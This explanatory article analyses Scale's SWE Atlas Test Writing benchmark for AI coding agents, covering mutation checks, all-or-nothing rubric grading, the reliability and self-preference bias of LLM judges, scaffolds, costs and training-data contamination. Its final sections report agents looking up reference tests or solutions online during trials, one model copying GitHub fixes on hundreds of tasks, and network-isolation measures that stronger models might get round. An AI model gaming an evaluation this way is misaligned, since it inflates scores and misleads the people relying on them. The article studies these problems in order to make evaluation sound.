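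The seven models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3-Coder, Kimi K2, GLM-4.6 and GPT-oss-120B. All came out in 2025, more than a year ago, so these percentages are a poor guide to what the agents at the top of the Test Writing leaderboard can do. The gap between easy and hard mutants is more informative because it compares results from the same models on the same problems.

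Some of that gap exists because the researchers threw out mutants that a model's tests caught easily, which was bound to lower the scores of other models' tests. To check whether the mutants were realistic, they also compared a sample of 100 of each kind with the original bugs. The tests that had exposed the real bug also caught 70% of the agent's mutants, compared with 39% of the rule-based ones. By this measure, the agent's mutants were more like real faults.

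Claude models might also find it easier to catch faults that a Claude model wrote. To check this, the researchers had DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-Coder write replacement mutants for all 500 Python problems and scored the seven models again on repairing tests. No model's score moved by more than 1.5 percentage points.

A mutant can survive even when the tests are good. In one example from Sun and colleagues, the mutant changes the error message "Resource not found" to "The requested item does not exist". A good engineer might choose not to test the exact wording of a message, so that a colleague can improve it later without breaking the tests. That sensible decision would lower the test suite's score. SWE Atlas's stubs avoid this kind of dispute, because a mail function that does nothing with the mail is clearly broken.

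SWE-Mutation also counts a mutant as caught when the test suite as a whole detects it. Scale could adopt that rule and use several smaller faults for each task. In the shop example, one mutant might leave out the shipping and another might apply a discount twice, and the submission would pass if each mutant made at least one of its tests fail. An agent would then no longer fail the task for writing separate tests for the right and the wrong password, and `order.total() > 0` would no longer be enough to pass. Task authors would have more work, because they would have to choose several faults that any sensible answer to a loosely worded request should catch.

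## Checking that the tests cover what was asked

An agent can pass the mutation check with a single good test. The rubric check uses the experts' checklist to identify tests the agent should have written but didn't.

### Four groups of rubric items

Scale Labs illustrates the checklist with a task from paperless-ngx, the document archive. The task is about the program's exporter, which copies a user's documents into a folder so that the user can restore them later. The request asks for five integration tests:

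1. Export everything, wipe the database and import it all again.
2. Export twice. The second export should skip unchanged files but copy a file again if its timestamp has changed.
3. Do the same with checksums, short codes calculated from a file's contents, instead of timestamps.
4. Delete a document and export again, with and without the option that cleans up leftover files.
5. Change a document's details when its filename depends on them, and check that the next export moves the file.

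The rubric items for this task, as for every other, fall into four groups:

| Group | What it checks | Example from the exporter task | Counts toward the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The tests cover every required case | A test checks that importing into an empty database brings back all the documents | Yes |
| Placement | The tests are in the right part of the project | The test for scenario 1 is in `test_management_exporter.py` | No |
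| Suite conventions | The tests follow the habits of the whole project | Every test's name starts with `test_` | No |
| Bucket conventions | The tests follow the habits of the tests around them | The tests start the exporter with the existing `_do_export` helper function | No |

The comprehensiveness items are more detailed than the request. In the exporter task they are numbered up to at least 1.15, or about three for each scenario. An agent can therefore write all five tests and still fail because one of them doesn't check a detail, such as whether the exporter removes the old folder after moving a file.

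The k6 task has only five must-haves, and Scale Labs doesn't give the average number across all the tasks. Each item in the k6 rubric has an "importance" label, as do the items in Scale AI's *SWE-Atlas QnA*, the released data for Codebase QnA, so anyone who downloads the tasks can count the must-haves.

### Why only coverage counts

Scale Labs treats comprehensiveness as a question of correctness and the other groups as information about quality. This makes sense because a test in the wrong file can still catch a bug. Conventions are also more a matter of taste, and an outside expert can misjudge them.

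Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark that takes the opposite approach. It tests whether a project's maintainer would accept the agent's change, so its criteria include style and the project's own standards. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They can describe their project's conventions with authority, which is harder for an engineer who has studied the code for one task.

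Scale's choice means that an agent could resolve the exporter task while ignoring a direct instruction. The request includes an instruction to reuse an existing test class, with its setup code and helper functions, but the items that check for this belong to the two convention groups. Scale could fix this by making an item a must-have whenever the request states it, whichever group it belongs to.

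### The arithmetic of all-or-nothing grading

Suppose a task has eight must-haves, and an agent meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it meets all eight, as it must to pass, is 0.9 multiplied by itself eight times:

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

So an agent that gets nine items in ten right fails more than half of such tasks. The result also depends heavily on how many must-haves there are:

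| Chance of meeting each item | All 5 | All 8 | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 17% | 4% |
| 90% | 59% | 43% | 21% |
| 95% | 77% | 66% | 46% |
| 98% | 90% | 85% | 74% |

Real items are correlated. An agent that forgets the checksum test, for example, misses every item about checksums, so its mistakes are concentrated in fewer submissions. For the same share of items met, more of its submissions will meet every item than the table shows.

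The launch results show how this all-or-nothing rule widens the differences between models. Scale Labs charts a comprehensiveness pass rate of 62% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 33% for MiniMax M2.5. These are almost certainly shares of submissions that met every must-have. If Opus 4.7 had met individual items only 62% of the time, it would have passed a five-item task about 9% of the time, but it resolved 43% of all tasks. If each task had eight independent must-haves, the two models would have to meet about 94% and 87% of individual items to reach those pass rates, so a 7-point gap on individual items would become a 29-point gap in the pass rate.

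Siegel's case for strictness is that agents can often get part of the way but struggle to finish with the completeness that real engineering requires. This argument is especially strong for tests, because a reviewer can see a bad test but has to know the code well enough to think of a missing one. The resolve rate is also easy to interpret as the share of attempts that a developer could accept without adding anything.

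But under this rule, a submission that meets seven of eight must-haves scores zero, the same as an empty one, even though most developers would happily accept it and write the last test themselves. Splitting the same request into fifteen items instead of five also makes a task harder, for reasons unrelated to the agent.

The rule also gives all must-haves the same weight. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended engineering tasks, ranks most of its 1,287 criteria by severity instead. A "crux" is the point of the task, and no task has more than two. Missing a "critical" criterion makes the work unacceptable, missing a "major" one may do so, and missing a "minor" one rarely decides the outcome. With labels like these, Scale could fail an agent for leaving out the re-import in the exporter task but only take off points for leaving out the old folder.

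Partial credit alone would mislead in the other direction. By the estimate above, it would have given Opus 4.7 a coverage score of 94%, even though more than a third of its submissions lacked something an expert considered essential. It would probably be best to keep the resolve rate as the headline and publish the average share of must-haves met beside it, so readers can see whether an agent usually misses one case or half of them. Scale already calculates such shares. In the SWE Atlas paper, it reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.67 on the rubric of one Codebase QnA task and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.33.

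### The cases agents leave out

Agents mostly test what programmers call the happy path, in which everything goes as intended. Scale Labs looked at why submissions failed the rubric check and found three gaps, which the exporter task can illustrate.

- **What should not happen.** The exporter should delete leftover files only if the user chooses the cleanup option. An agent that tests only the option will miss a fault that makes the exporter delete them every time, and some users may have been keeping those files on purpose.

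- **What should stay unchanged.** When one file's timestamp changes, the exporter should copy that file and leave the rest alone. A test that looks only at the changed file would pass even if the exporter copied everything again. With 10,000 documents, that fault would make a quick update as slow as a full export.

- **The scenario the request meant.** Agents occasionally get this wrong. Asked to test the checksum mode, an agent might change a file's timestamp instead. The test would run and look reasonable, but it would repeat scenario 2 and leave scenario 3 untested.

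One plausible reason for the first two gaps is that agents learn what code does partly by running it. An agent can see a file that the exporter copied into the folder, but when the exporter correctly skips a file, there is no new file to notice.

Rubrics can have gaps too. The k6 request includes a test that the executor completes all its iterations, but the matching must-have only requires a test that it returns no error when they complete. The judge could accept a test that never counted the iterations, and that test might miss an executor that stopped after 199 of 200 without returning an error.

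### Misplaced tests and unused helpers

Although the other three groups don't affect the score, Scale Labs has published pass rates for them. These are the results for eight models at launch, all in mini-SWE-agent:

| Model | Comprehensiveness | Placement | Suite conventions | Bucket conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62% | 56% | 82% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 70% | 79% | 64% |
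| GPT-5.3 Codex | 57% | 81% | 81% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 49% | 81% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 77% | 82% | 58% |
| GLM-5 | 46% | 78% | 85% | 61% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 38% | 72% | 79% | 60% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 33% | 73% | 78% | 60% |

Stronger models cover more cases but don't place their tests better. MiniMax M2.5 had the worst coverage of the eight models but scored much higher than both Claude models on placement.

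Claude Opus 4.6 did worst on placement because it kept creating new test files. In one task it created `test_add_header.py`, named after the function under test, when the project already had `test_email_utils.py` for that group of functions. In other cases it chose the wrong folder, such as `tests/dashboard` for tests that belonged in `tests/handler`. These mistakes are quick to fix, but if nobody does, the next developer may look in the usual file, find no test for the function and write a duplicate.

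The scaffold accounts for part of this. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did about 10 points better on placement in their native scaffolds, so the table understates how well Opus 4.6 does on placement in Claude Code.

The models hardly differ on suite conventions, probably because an agent can pick up the testing framework and the naming style from almost any test file. Bucket conventions are harder because the agent has to read the neighboring tests and find the helper functions they share. Tests that ignore those helpers work just as well at first, but when the exporter's setup changes, someone has to edit ten tests instead of one helper function.

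### Missing cases or weak assertions

The paper's results fit the leaderboard page, which puts missing cases first, better than Siegel's May post, which puts weak assertions first. All eight models passed the mutation check more often than the rubric check, by about 10 to 15 points. Opus 4.7 passed the rubric check 62% of the time, so its mutation pass rate was about 72% to 77%. With perfect assertions but no new cases, its resolve rate could have risen to 62% at most. If it had covered every case but failed the mutation check as often as before, its resolve rate could have reached the mid-70s.

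The two kinds of failure also seem largely unrelated. Opus 4.7 resolved 43% of the tasks, near the 47% expected if the two checks were unrelated (0.62 × 0.75). If the same submissions had failed both checks, it would have resolved close to 62%. An agent that thinks of every case is apparently not much more likely to write assertions that detect a fault.

This comparison ranks the checks rather than the underlying mistakes. Because the stubs let through assertions like `order.total() > 0`, mutation failures understate how common weak assertions are. Mutation failures also include tests with sound assertions that check something irrelevant. Siegel could still be right about weak assertions, but Scale would have to sort the failures by cause to show it.

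### How the judge works

The judge is the same model that checks the manifest, Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. For each rubric item, it receives the item, the request and the agent's changes, and returns a yes or no with a short justification. It reads the tests but doesn't run them.

Scale Labs printed the judge's instructions for the Refactoring tasks in its paper and released the Test Writing version with the benchmark's data. Under the Refactoring instructions, the judge decides only whether the submission meets the item, not whether the item is a good idea. The submission must meet every requirement in an item, but if the item lists examples after words like "such as", one of them is enough.

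These rules make the judge more predictable, but they also make it literal. If the Test Writing version has the same rules, the k6 item that names `assert.Equal` allows no alternatives, because it doesn't say "such as". The judge also has little background information. In *sudo L7*, each task's author writes notes for the grader that point to the relevant files and lines of code, while Scale relies on self-contained items.

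### How often the judge agrees with people

Scale Labs measured the judge's reliability with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by luck. Suppose two graders each say yes to 80 items out of 100. They both say yes to 75 and both say no to 15, so they agree on 90%. But if they had answered at random in the same proportions, they would both have said yes to 64% of the items (0.8 × 0.8) and no to 4% (0.2 × 0.2), and would have agreed on 68% anyway. Kappa is the share of the remaining 32 points that they achieved:

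κ = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the graders did no better than chance.

To choose a judge, Scale Labs collected 200 human gradings and compared them with the verdicts of three models. Opus 4.5 agreed with people at a kappa of 0.88, GPT-5 at 0.84 and Gemini 3 Pro at 0.78. If people said yes to between 50% and 80% of the items, a kappa of 0.88 means that Opus 4.5 disagreed with them on about 4% to 6%. This is good agreement, and people may have been wrong in some of the disagreements.

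But 200 gradings is a small sample, and it covers all three parts of SWE Atlas. If Scale divided it evenly, about 67 came from Test Writing, roughly the number of items in four tasks. With 200 gradings, each kappa has a margin of error of around 0.07, so the results don't show that Opus 4.5 is a better judge than GPT-5.

A larger comparison, with 1,306 judgments, measured how well three newer models agree with one another:

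| Pair of judges | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.74 |

The Claude model tested here is Opus 4.6, so the results don't directly measure Opus 4.5, the judge that Scale uses. The other two judges agree with each other more than either agrees with Opus 4.6. These numbers aren't enough to tell whether Opus 4.6 was more lenient, stricter or just different.

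Scale Labs also checked whether Opus 4.5 gives the same verdict when it grades the same answer repeatedly. Its verdicts matched across all five runs on 99.2% of 510 items, so they varied on about four. However, the answers came from 30 Codebase QnA submissions and were written explanations rather than test code. The check also doesn't show that the verdicts are accurate, since Opus 4.5 could make the same mistake in every run.

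### How small errors add up

All-or-nothing grading magnifies the judge's mistakes as well as the agent's. If the judge wrongly rejects 2% of the items that a submission meets, a perfect submission with eight must-haves passes only 85% of the time (0.98⁸). With fifteen must-haves, it passes only 74% of the time.

Mistakes in the agent's favor don't make up for this. If the judge also wrongly marks 2% of missed items as covered, a submission that lacks one case out of eight still passes less than 2% of the time. An agent whose submissions are complete 70% of the time and lack one case the other 30% would have a measured pass rate of about 60%. The judge's errors therefore probably lower every agent's score, and even a perfect agent might not get close to 100%.

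Averaging three runs of each task reduces random errors, but a judge this repeatable probably makes most of its errors consistently and will fail the same correct solution in all three trials.

Changing the judge could change scores considerably. At a kappa of 0.74, two judges disagree on roughly one item in ten, depending on the mix of answers. At that rate, they would give identical verdicts on all eight must-haves only about 43% of the time, though they would often reach the same overall result for different reasons. Scale Labs recommends that developers use one version of the judge and compare only scores from that version. This keeps the comparison fair, but it also means that a model over a year old grades the work of much stronger ones.

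### Whether a Claude judge favors Claude agents

Claude models hold the top three places on the leaderboard, and a Claude model grades submissions against the rubric. Several recent studies have found that LLM judges favor their own output, a bias called self-preference.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence because it used yes-or-no items and included code. The researchers took 177 programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and turned each hidden test into a rubric item. Twelve models wrote solutions, and each model then judged whether all the solutions, including its own, would pass. Because the tests can be run, the researchers knew the right answer every time.

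They counted how often a judge wrongly predicted that code would pass a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made this mistake 1.78 times as often with its own code as with code from unrelated models. With code from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same family, the ratio was 1.62. Haiku's bias toward its own code was nearly the same as its bias toward Sonnet's. GPT-5 had a much larger bias, with ratios of 20 for its own code and 12 for code from a related model, although it was the most accurate judge overall.

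The bias remains even after accounting for the possibility that strong models make subtler mistakes, which any judge would find harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared only solutions that were about equally hard to judge, Sonnet's ratio stayed between 1.3 and 2.8.

However, neither Claude model favored itself or its relative on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with expert-written rubrics. The researchers also found that yes-or-no items produced much less self-preference than asking a judge to pick the better of two answers. This supports Scale's choice of a checklist over a general comparison of submissions.

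Other studies confirm that Claude models can be biased judges, but their setups are less like Test Writing's. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) estimated a judge's bias toward its own answers separately from its bias toward its family's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the GPT models overrated their own answers, while some weaker Claude models hardly did. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight newer models, including Claude Opus 5, ranked their own and one another's answers to 620 questions from doctors. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, even though the answers carried no names. Giving the judges a rubric did not remove the effect, but they were ranking whole answers rather than checking each one against a specific rubric item.

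A bias like Sonnet's would probably have a small effect on Test Writing. Suppose the judge overlooks 5% of the missing cases in submissions from unrelated models. At a ratio of 1.62, it would overlook 8% in submissions from Claude models. If 30% of a Claude agent's submissions lacked exactly one must-have, the difference would add about one point to the agent's score. Claude Fable 5.1 leads the best agent from another company by 13 points. Self-preference could explain that whole lead only if the judge overlooked a large share of all missing cases, which is unlikely given its agreement with people.

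The launch results are also evidence against a large bias, since GPT-5.4 in Codex ranked first under the same judge. But Opus 4.5 now grades Claude models released long after it, and none of these studies tested a judge on its own successors.

Scale already has some of the data needed to investigate this. Its 200 human gradings covered responses by both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, so it could check whether the judge scored its own responses higher than people did. It could also have GPT and Gemini models regrade the leading agents' submissions and take a majority vote, without rerunning the agents. When Pombal and colleagues combined judges from five model families in this way, the ratio for Sonnet's code fell from 1.78 to 1.29. It stayed above 1 partly because judges from different companies tend to overlook the same mistakes.

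## Running an agent without letting it find the answers

An agent's score also depends on the conditions it works under. More time, more steps or a better scaffold can help it write better tests. Internet access can raise its score without showing that it writes better tests, because it may be able to download the tests it is supposed to write.

### From download to score

Scale runs the benchmark with Harbor. OpenModal's *Running SWE-bench with Harbor* describes the steps of a run for SWE-bench, and a Test Writing trial follows the same pattern:

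1. Harbor downloads a task and starts its container.
2. The scaffold starts inside the container and gives the model the request.
3. The agent explores the code, writes its tests, runs them and saves the manifest.
4. Harbor runs the grading checks and reports the result.
5. Harbor removes the container.

It makes sense to try a single task first. With the options from OpenModal's guide, the command for GPT-5.4 in mini-SWE-agent would be:

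```
harbor run -d scale-ai/swe-atlas-tw \
  --agent mini-swe-agent \
  --model openai/gpt-5.4 \
  --n-tasks 1
```

The user needs access to two models, the one under test and Claude Opus 4.5, the judge.

Scale Labs rents its containers from Modal, a cloud-computing company. Each has 16 processors, 16 gigabytes of memory and a time limit of six hours. On SWE-Bench Pro, CAIS gave agents only 8 processors and 100 minutes per task. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) allowed 50 minutes, and 78 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's 642 runs hit the limit. Of those, 65 still passed with the code they had written by then, so a six-hour limit should seldom decide whether an agent passes.

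Every agent attempts each task three times, for a total of 270 trials, and its score is the average resolve rate. Agents in mini-SWE-agent also have a step limit. Each step is one bash command, although a model can chain several commands into one. On July 28, 2026, Scale Labs announced that it had raised the limit from 250 steps to 500 for newer models, to give them more room to explore.

The change makes some comparisons less fair. GLM 5.2 scored 41.5% with the higher limit, while its predecessor GLM 5 scored 28.7% with the lower one, so some of the 13-point difference could come from the extra steps. Scale could check this by counting how many of GLM 5's trials ended at step 250. Reasoning settings also differed at launch, when Scale Labs set GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 to "xHigh" but Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to "High".

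Anyone reproducing Scale's numbers should use its instructions as well as its limits, because Scale rewrote mini-SWE-agent's standard instructions, which are about fixing issues, for test writing. Harbor itself seems to have little effect on scores. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 mini in mini-SWE-agent solved 54.5% of the tasks in Harbor and 56.3% in the official run, according to Harbor's *SWE-bench Verified* page.

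### What a full run costs

Scale Labs calculated the cost per task from the number of tokens (pieces of text) that each model used and its developer's published prices. Multiplying by 270 trials gives a rough price for the whole benchmark:

| Model | Cost per task | Full run |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | about $0.35 | about $95 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | about $1.15 | about $310 |
| GPT-5.4 | about $1.90 | about $510 |

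These averages combine Test Writing with Codebase QnA, which accounts for 372 of the 642 trials in each average, so Test Writing alone could cost noticeably more or less. The prices also date from spring, and the models no longer lead. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both cost more per task than GPT-5.4 but scored lower on the two parts combined.

The figures cover only the agent's own model, so the judge and container rental cost extra. With an average of 17.1 rubric items per task, the judge has to give about 4,600 verdicts in a full run, plus 270 on the manifests. A user who needs only the resolve rate could have the judge grade only the must-have items, which would cut the rubric from 14 items to 5 in the k6 task.

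### Choosing a scaffold

SWE-bench has a separate leaderboard that uses mini-SWE-agent to compare models on equal terms. Entries on its main leaderboard range from simple loops to systems that make several attempts and review them, so a high score there may depend heavily on the software around the model. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, adds that scores also depend on prompts and on incidental settings such as step limits and spending caps.

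Siegel defends native scaffolds by arguing that people use models and scaffolds together. A company choosing between Claude Code and Codex should therefore look at native scores, while a researcher comparing the models themselves should use the mini-SWE-agent scores.

Scale Labs ran four models both ways. The differences below, in percentage points, use unrounded scores:

| Model | Test Writing, native | Test Writing, mini-SWE-agent | Native advantage on Test Writing | Native advantage across SWE Atlas |
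|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44.4% | 40.0% | +4.4 | +5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38.5% | 43.3% | −4.7 | +3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.7% | 36.1% | +0.6 | +3.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.2% | 29.8% | +1.4 | +1.5 |

Siegel's statement that models score noticeably higher in their native scaffolds is true of the suite as a whole, where all four models gained, by 3.3 points on average. There is little sign of it in Test Writing, where the average gain was only 0.4 points and Opus 4.7 did worse in Claude Code. On Refactoring, Opus 4.7 gained 10 points from Claude Code.

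One possible reason is that Claude Code lets a model delegate parts of a task to other agents. Opus 4.6 did this 2.6 times per trial on Codebase QnA, where the agents could investigate different parts of a large project at once. A handful of tests for one behavior is harder to divide up. But delegation can't be the whole explanation, because Codex didn't support it in Harbor at the time, and GPT-5.4 still gained 4.5 points on Codebase QnA from using Codex.

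Studies of issue resolution suggest that the scaffold matters more for weaker models. On SWE-Bench Pro, CAIS compared the Codex scaffold with Terminus-2, which offers only a command line. Codex raised the score of GPT-5.4 by 4 points and that of GPT-5.4 nano, a much smaller version, by 15. Dan and colleagues ran three newer models in three scaffolds each. The scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 varied by less than 2 points, while those of Inkling, the weakest of the three, varied by 7.5. But the two stronger models solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, so they had little room to improve, whereas models have more room on Test Writing.

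The scaffold can also change how many tokens a model uses. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and half as many in a scaffold called Pi, with nearly the same accuracy. GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in all three scaffolds. In these runs, mini-SWE-agent stopped any command that took longer than 30 seconds, its default limit. If Scale kept that default, it could cause problems in Test Writing, where the run script may take a long time, according to the instructions. An agent would have to run the tests in the background and check on them later.

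The leaderboard ranks both kinds of scaffold in one list. Gemini 3.8 Flash is in fourth place with 53.7% in mini-SWE-agent, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 50.7% in Codex. That 3-point gap is smaller than the gap between GPT-5.4's two scores, so it is weak evidence about which model writes better tests.

### Whether exploring the code helps

Across SWE Atlas, Opus 4.6 made many more tool calls (single actions, such as searching the project or running a command) in Claude Code than in mini-SWE-agent, even with the same reasoning setting. But its Test Writing score barely changed.

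Siegel wrote in a May post that "investigation correlates directly with success" across the suite. The evidence for this is much weaker in Test Writing than in the other two parts. In Test Writing, Scale Labs found only a weak correlation between searching and pass rate, and no clear pattern for handling files or running code. In Refactoring, it found that searching and reading the code were strongly correlated with pass rate. In Codebase QnA, the best models ran a great deal of code, and GPT-5.4 performed more than twice as many operations as Opus 4.6.

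This difference makes sense. An agent moving a function has to find every file that uses it, and missing one can make it fail the task. An agent writing tests needs to find the relevant function, the neighboring tests and their helpers. After that, the hard part is thinking of cases the existing tests leave out, which searching helps with less.

The timing of exploration may matter more than the amount. GPT-5.4 did much of its searching at the start of a trial, while Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro searched later. Unlike Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 also ran a lot of code near the end to check their work. Scale Labs attributes GPT-5.4's high score partly to its deep exploration, but three models are too few to show this. GPT-5.4 may be better at writing tests for other reasons.

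Comparing different runs of the same model avoids that problem. Dan and colleagues did this for issue resolution and found that running tests after the last edit roughly doubled the odds of success for all three of their models. The typical failed run also produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as the typical successful one. A long run can be a sign that the agent is stuck. Scale could repeat this analysis with the trials it already has.

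### Whether models remember the tests

The projects are public, so their tests, which are the answers, could be in the model's training data. Researchers call this contamination.

Scale's first defense is to choose projects with copyleft licenses, such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version of the code to release its source under the same license. The requirement presumably discourages developers of proprietary models from training on the code, but Scale concedes that it can't rule out such training. The argument is also weaker for models whose developers release the weights, such as the GLM series. Deleting the project's version history from the container doesn't address this problem, because the model is trained before the test begins.

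Scale Labs therefore checked whether successful submissions looked like copies. For each one, it took the set of lines the agent had added and compared it with the lines in the reference tests, ignoring differences in spacing. It measured the overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of lines that appear in both sets divided by the number that appear in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

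Suppose the agent adds 10 distinct lines, the reference tests have 12, and 2 lines appear in both. Together they have 20 distinct lines, so the similarity is 2/20, or 0.10. An exact copy would score 1.

| Part of SWE Atlas | Agent | Average Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Test Writing | Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 0.11 |
| Test Writing | Opus 4.7 in mini-SWE-agent | 0.10 |
| Test Writing | GPT-5.4 in Codex | 0.08 |
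| Test Writing | GPT-5.4 in mini-SWE-agent | 0.08 |
| Refactoring | Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 0.51 |
| Refactoring | GPT-5.4 in Codex | 0.35 |

The Refactoring figures are higher partly because there are fewer ways to complete those tasks than to write tests. Most Refactoring tasks specify the names and inputs of the new functions, and much of the code already exists and only has to be moved. Two engineers testing the same function can choose different names, values and setup code.

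The low Test Writing figures are good evidence that agents don't usually reproduce the reference tests word for word, but a low average could still include a few copies. If one submission in twenty were an exact copy and the others averaged 0.05, the overall average would be about 0.10.

A more serious limitation is that a model can remember what to test without remembering the code. Suppose the online shop ships orders over 50 dollars for free, and its reference tests include this one:

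```python
def test_free_shipping_over_50():
    order = Order(price=60, shipping=5)
    assert order.total() == 60
```

A model that had seen it during training might write:

```python
def test_large_orders_ship_free():
    big_order = make_order(80)
    assert big_order.total() == 80
```

The two tests have no line in common, so their similarity is 0, and comparing lines of code can't detect that the model has memorized the case that matters. The rubric gives credit for cases, and missing cases are the most common reason for failing Test Writing, so memorizing them could be very useful to an agent.

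The check is also out of date. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 were already available when the paper came out in May. Scale has since made the tasks, reference tests and rubrics public, and developers of later models could have trained on them, even by accident. Scale Labs warned that future models might overfit to the rubrics' vocabulary or to this set of projects. A new check would be much more informative about Claude Fable 5.1, the current leader, than the old one.

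### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI used a more direct method when it withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified in February. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. One task's tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description did not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it knew of the setting from a later release of Django.

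OpenAI then tested three models from different companies: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For each task, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, the correct fix and the tests, and had it question the other models for up to 15 turns to find out what they had memorized. A judging model rated how much of the answer they revealed, and a second check made sure GPT-5 had not leaked it to them. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

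This method tests directly for memorization, so it can detect it even when a model's submissions look original. Scale could adapt it by asking models which cases a project's tests cover, without letting them see the code. Scale would also need to compare the results with those from similar projects that the models can't have seen, because a good engineer could guess many of the cases.

Memorization probably distorts SWE-bench Verified and Test Writing differently. OpenAI found that many SWE-bench Verified tasks had tests that required details missing from the description. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. A model that remembered the name had a large advantage. In Test Writing, an agent can usually choose its own names, so remembering the exact text helps less than it does in SWE-bench Verified, while remembering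 which cases to test helps more.

OpenAI also looked for contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, which uses copyleft projects for the same reason. It found some, but the cases were much rarer and milder, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. That supports Scale's choice of copyleft projects, although the license doesn't eliminate the risk, and the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks that OpenAI recommended come from different projects than Test Writing's.

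### Looking up the answers during a trial

An agent may be able to find the missing tests online even if it hasn't memorized them. Scale's Harbor setup requires internet access inside the container, so the agent can reach the project's public repository even though its own copy has no version history.

Before publishing the paper in May, Scale Labs searched the agents' tool calls for attempts to look up solutions. Only two agents had made any, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both in the Codex scaffold. They had searched the project's online files in 4 of 210 trials, and all four trials failed. These figures appear to describe Refactoring, which has 70 tasks with three trials each. Scale Labs concluded that future versions should run without internet access.

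In its July 28 notice, Scale Labs reported that newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had started to look up existing solutions, mostly online and sometimes in software packages installed in the container. It said it had changed the Test Writing dataset to prevent this. The notice does not give the number of trials involved or the details of the change.

Looking for existing tests isn't necessarily dishonest. The standard instructions for the k6 task don't forbid it, and an engineer who found that the project's developers had already written the missing tests would be right to use them. But people mostly want agents to write tests that don't exist yet, and a score that includes copied tests overstates how well an agent can do this.

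Dan and colleagues report that one frontier model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks, about a third fewer. Claude Opus 5 did this much less, contacting code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs (5%) with the network open.

The effect on Test Writing could be smaller, because the project's own tests may not cover every must-have. Suppose an agent copied its answer in 10% of trials and passed each time. If it would have failed a third of those trials without copying, preventing the copying would lower its score by about 3 points.

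### Which scores Scale reran

Scale did not rerun the older models. Twelve of the leaderboard's entries from November also appear in the May paper, with the same scores to within a hundredth of a point. For example, GPT-5.4 in Codex has 44.36% in both, and Kimi K2.5 has 25.77%. New trials would almost certainly have changed some of the scores. Keeping the old scores is reasonable if the older models seldom looked anything up, as the May audit suggests.

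The scores of the two models in the notice are more doubtful, because Scale hasn't said whether Fable 5's 55.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 45.9% come from before or after the change. Scale Labs still listed Fable 5's June Refactoring score of 54.76% in October, so Scale evidently didn't rerun everything. But that doesn't settle whether it reran Test Writing, because the notice about changing the dataset is on the Test Writing page, while the one on the Scale Labs page for Codebase QnA mentions only the step limit.

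Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra are successors to the models in the notice, so they presumably ran on the changed dataset. This makes the top score of 67% more trustworthy than Fable 5's 55.6%. If lookups did inflate Fable 5's score, the improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 was larger than the difference between their leaderboard scores.

Anyone who runs the benchmark should use a copy from after July 28 and publish its revision number with the score. Scale AI already listed the Test Writing set as revision 2 in April, so "revision 2" alone doesn't show that a copy includes the July change.

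### Closing off the answers

The second version of SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale built with Reflection AI, has a stricter setup that Test Writing could adopt. While the agent works, its container can connect only to the model. Dan and colleagues also turn off any web tools that the scaffold runs outside the container. When the agent finishes, they copy its changes into a fresh container and grade them there, so nothing else it altered can affect the result. They ran this setup in Harbor, so the framework no longer prevents it.

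For SWE-Bench Pro, CAIS blocked a list of GitHub addresses. This is easier to set up than allowing only one address, but less safe, because the list may miss other sites that have the same code. CAIS also cautions that stronger models may find ways around its fixes.

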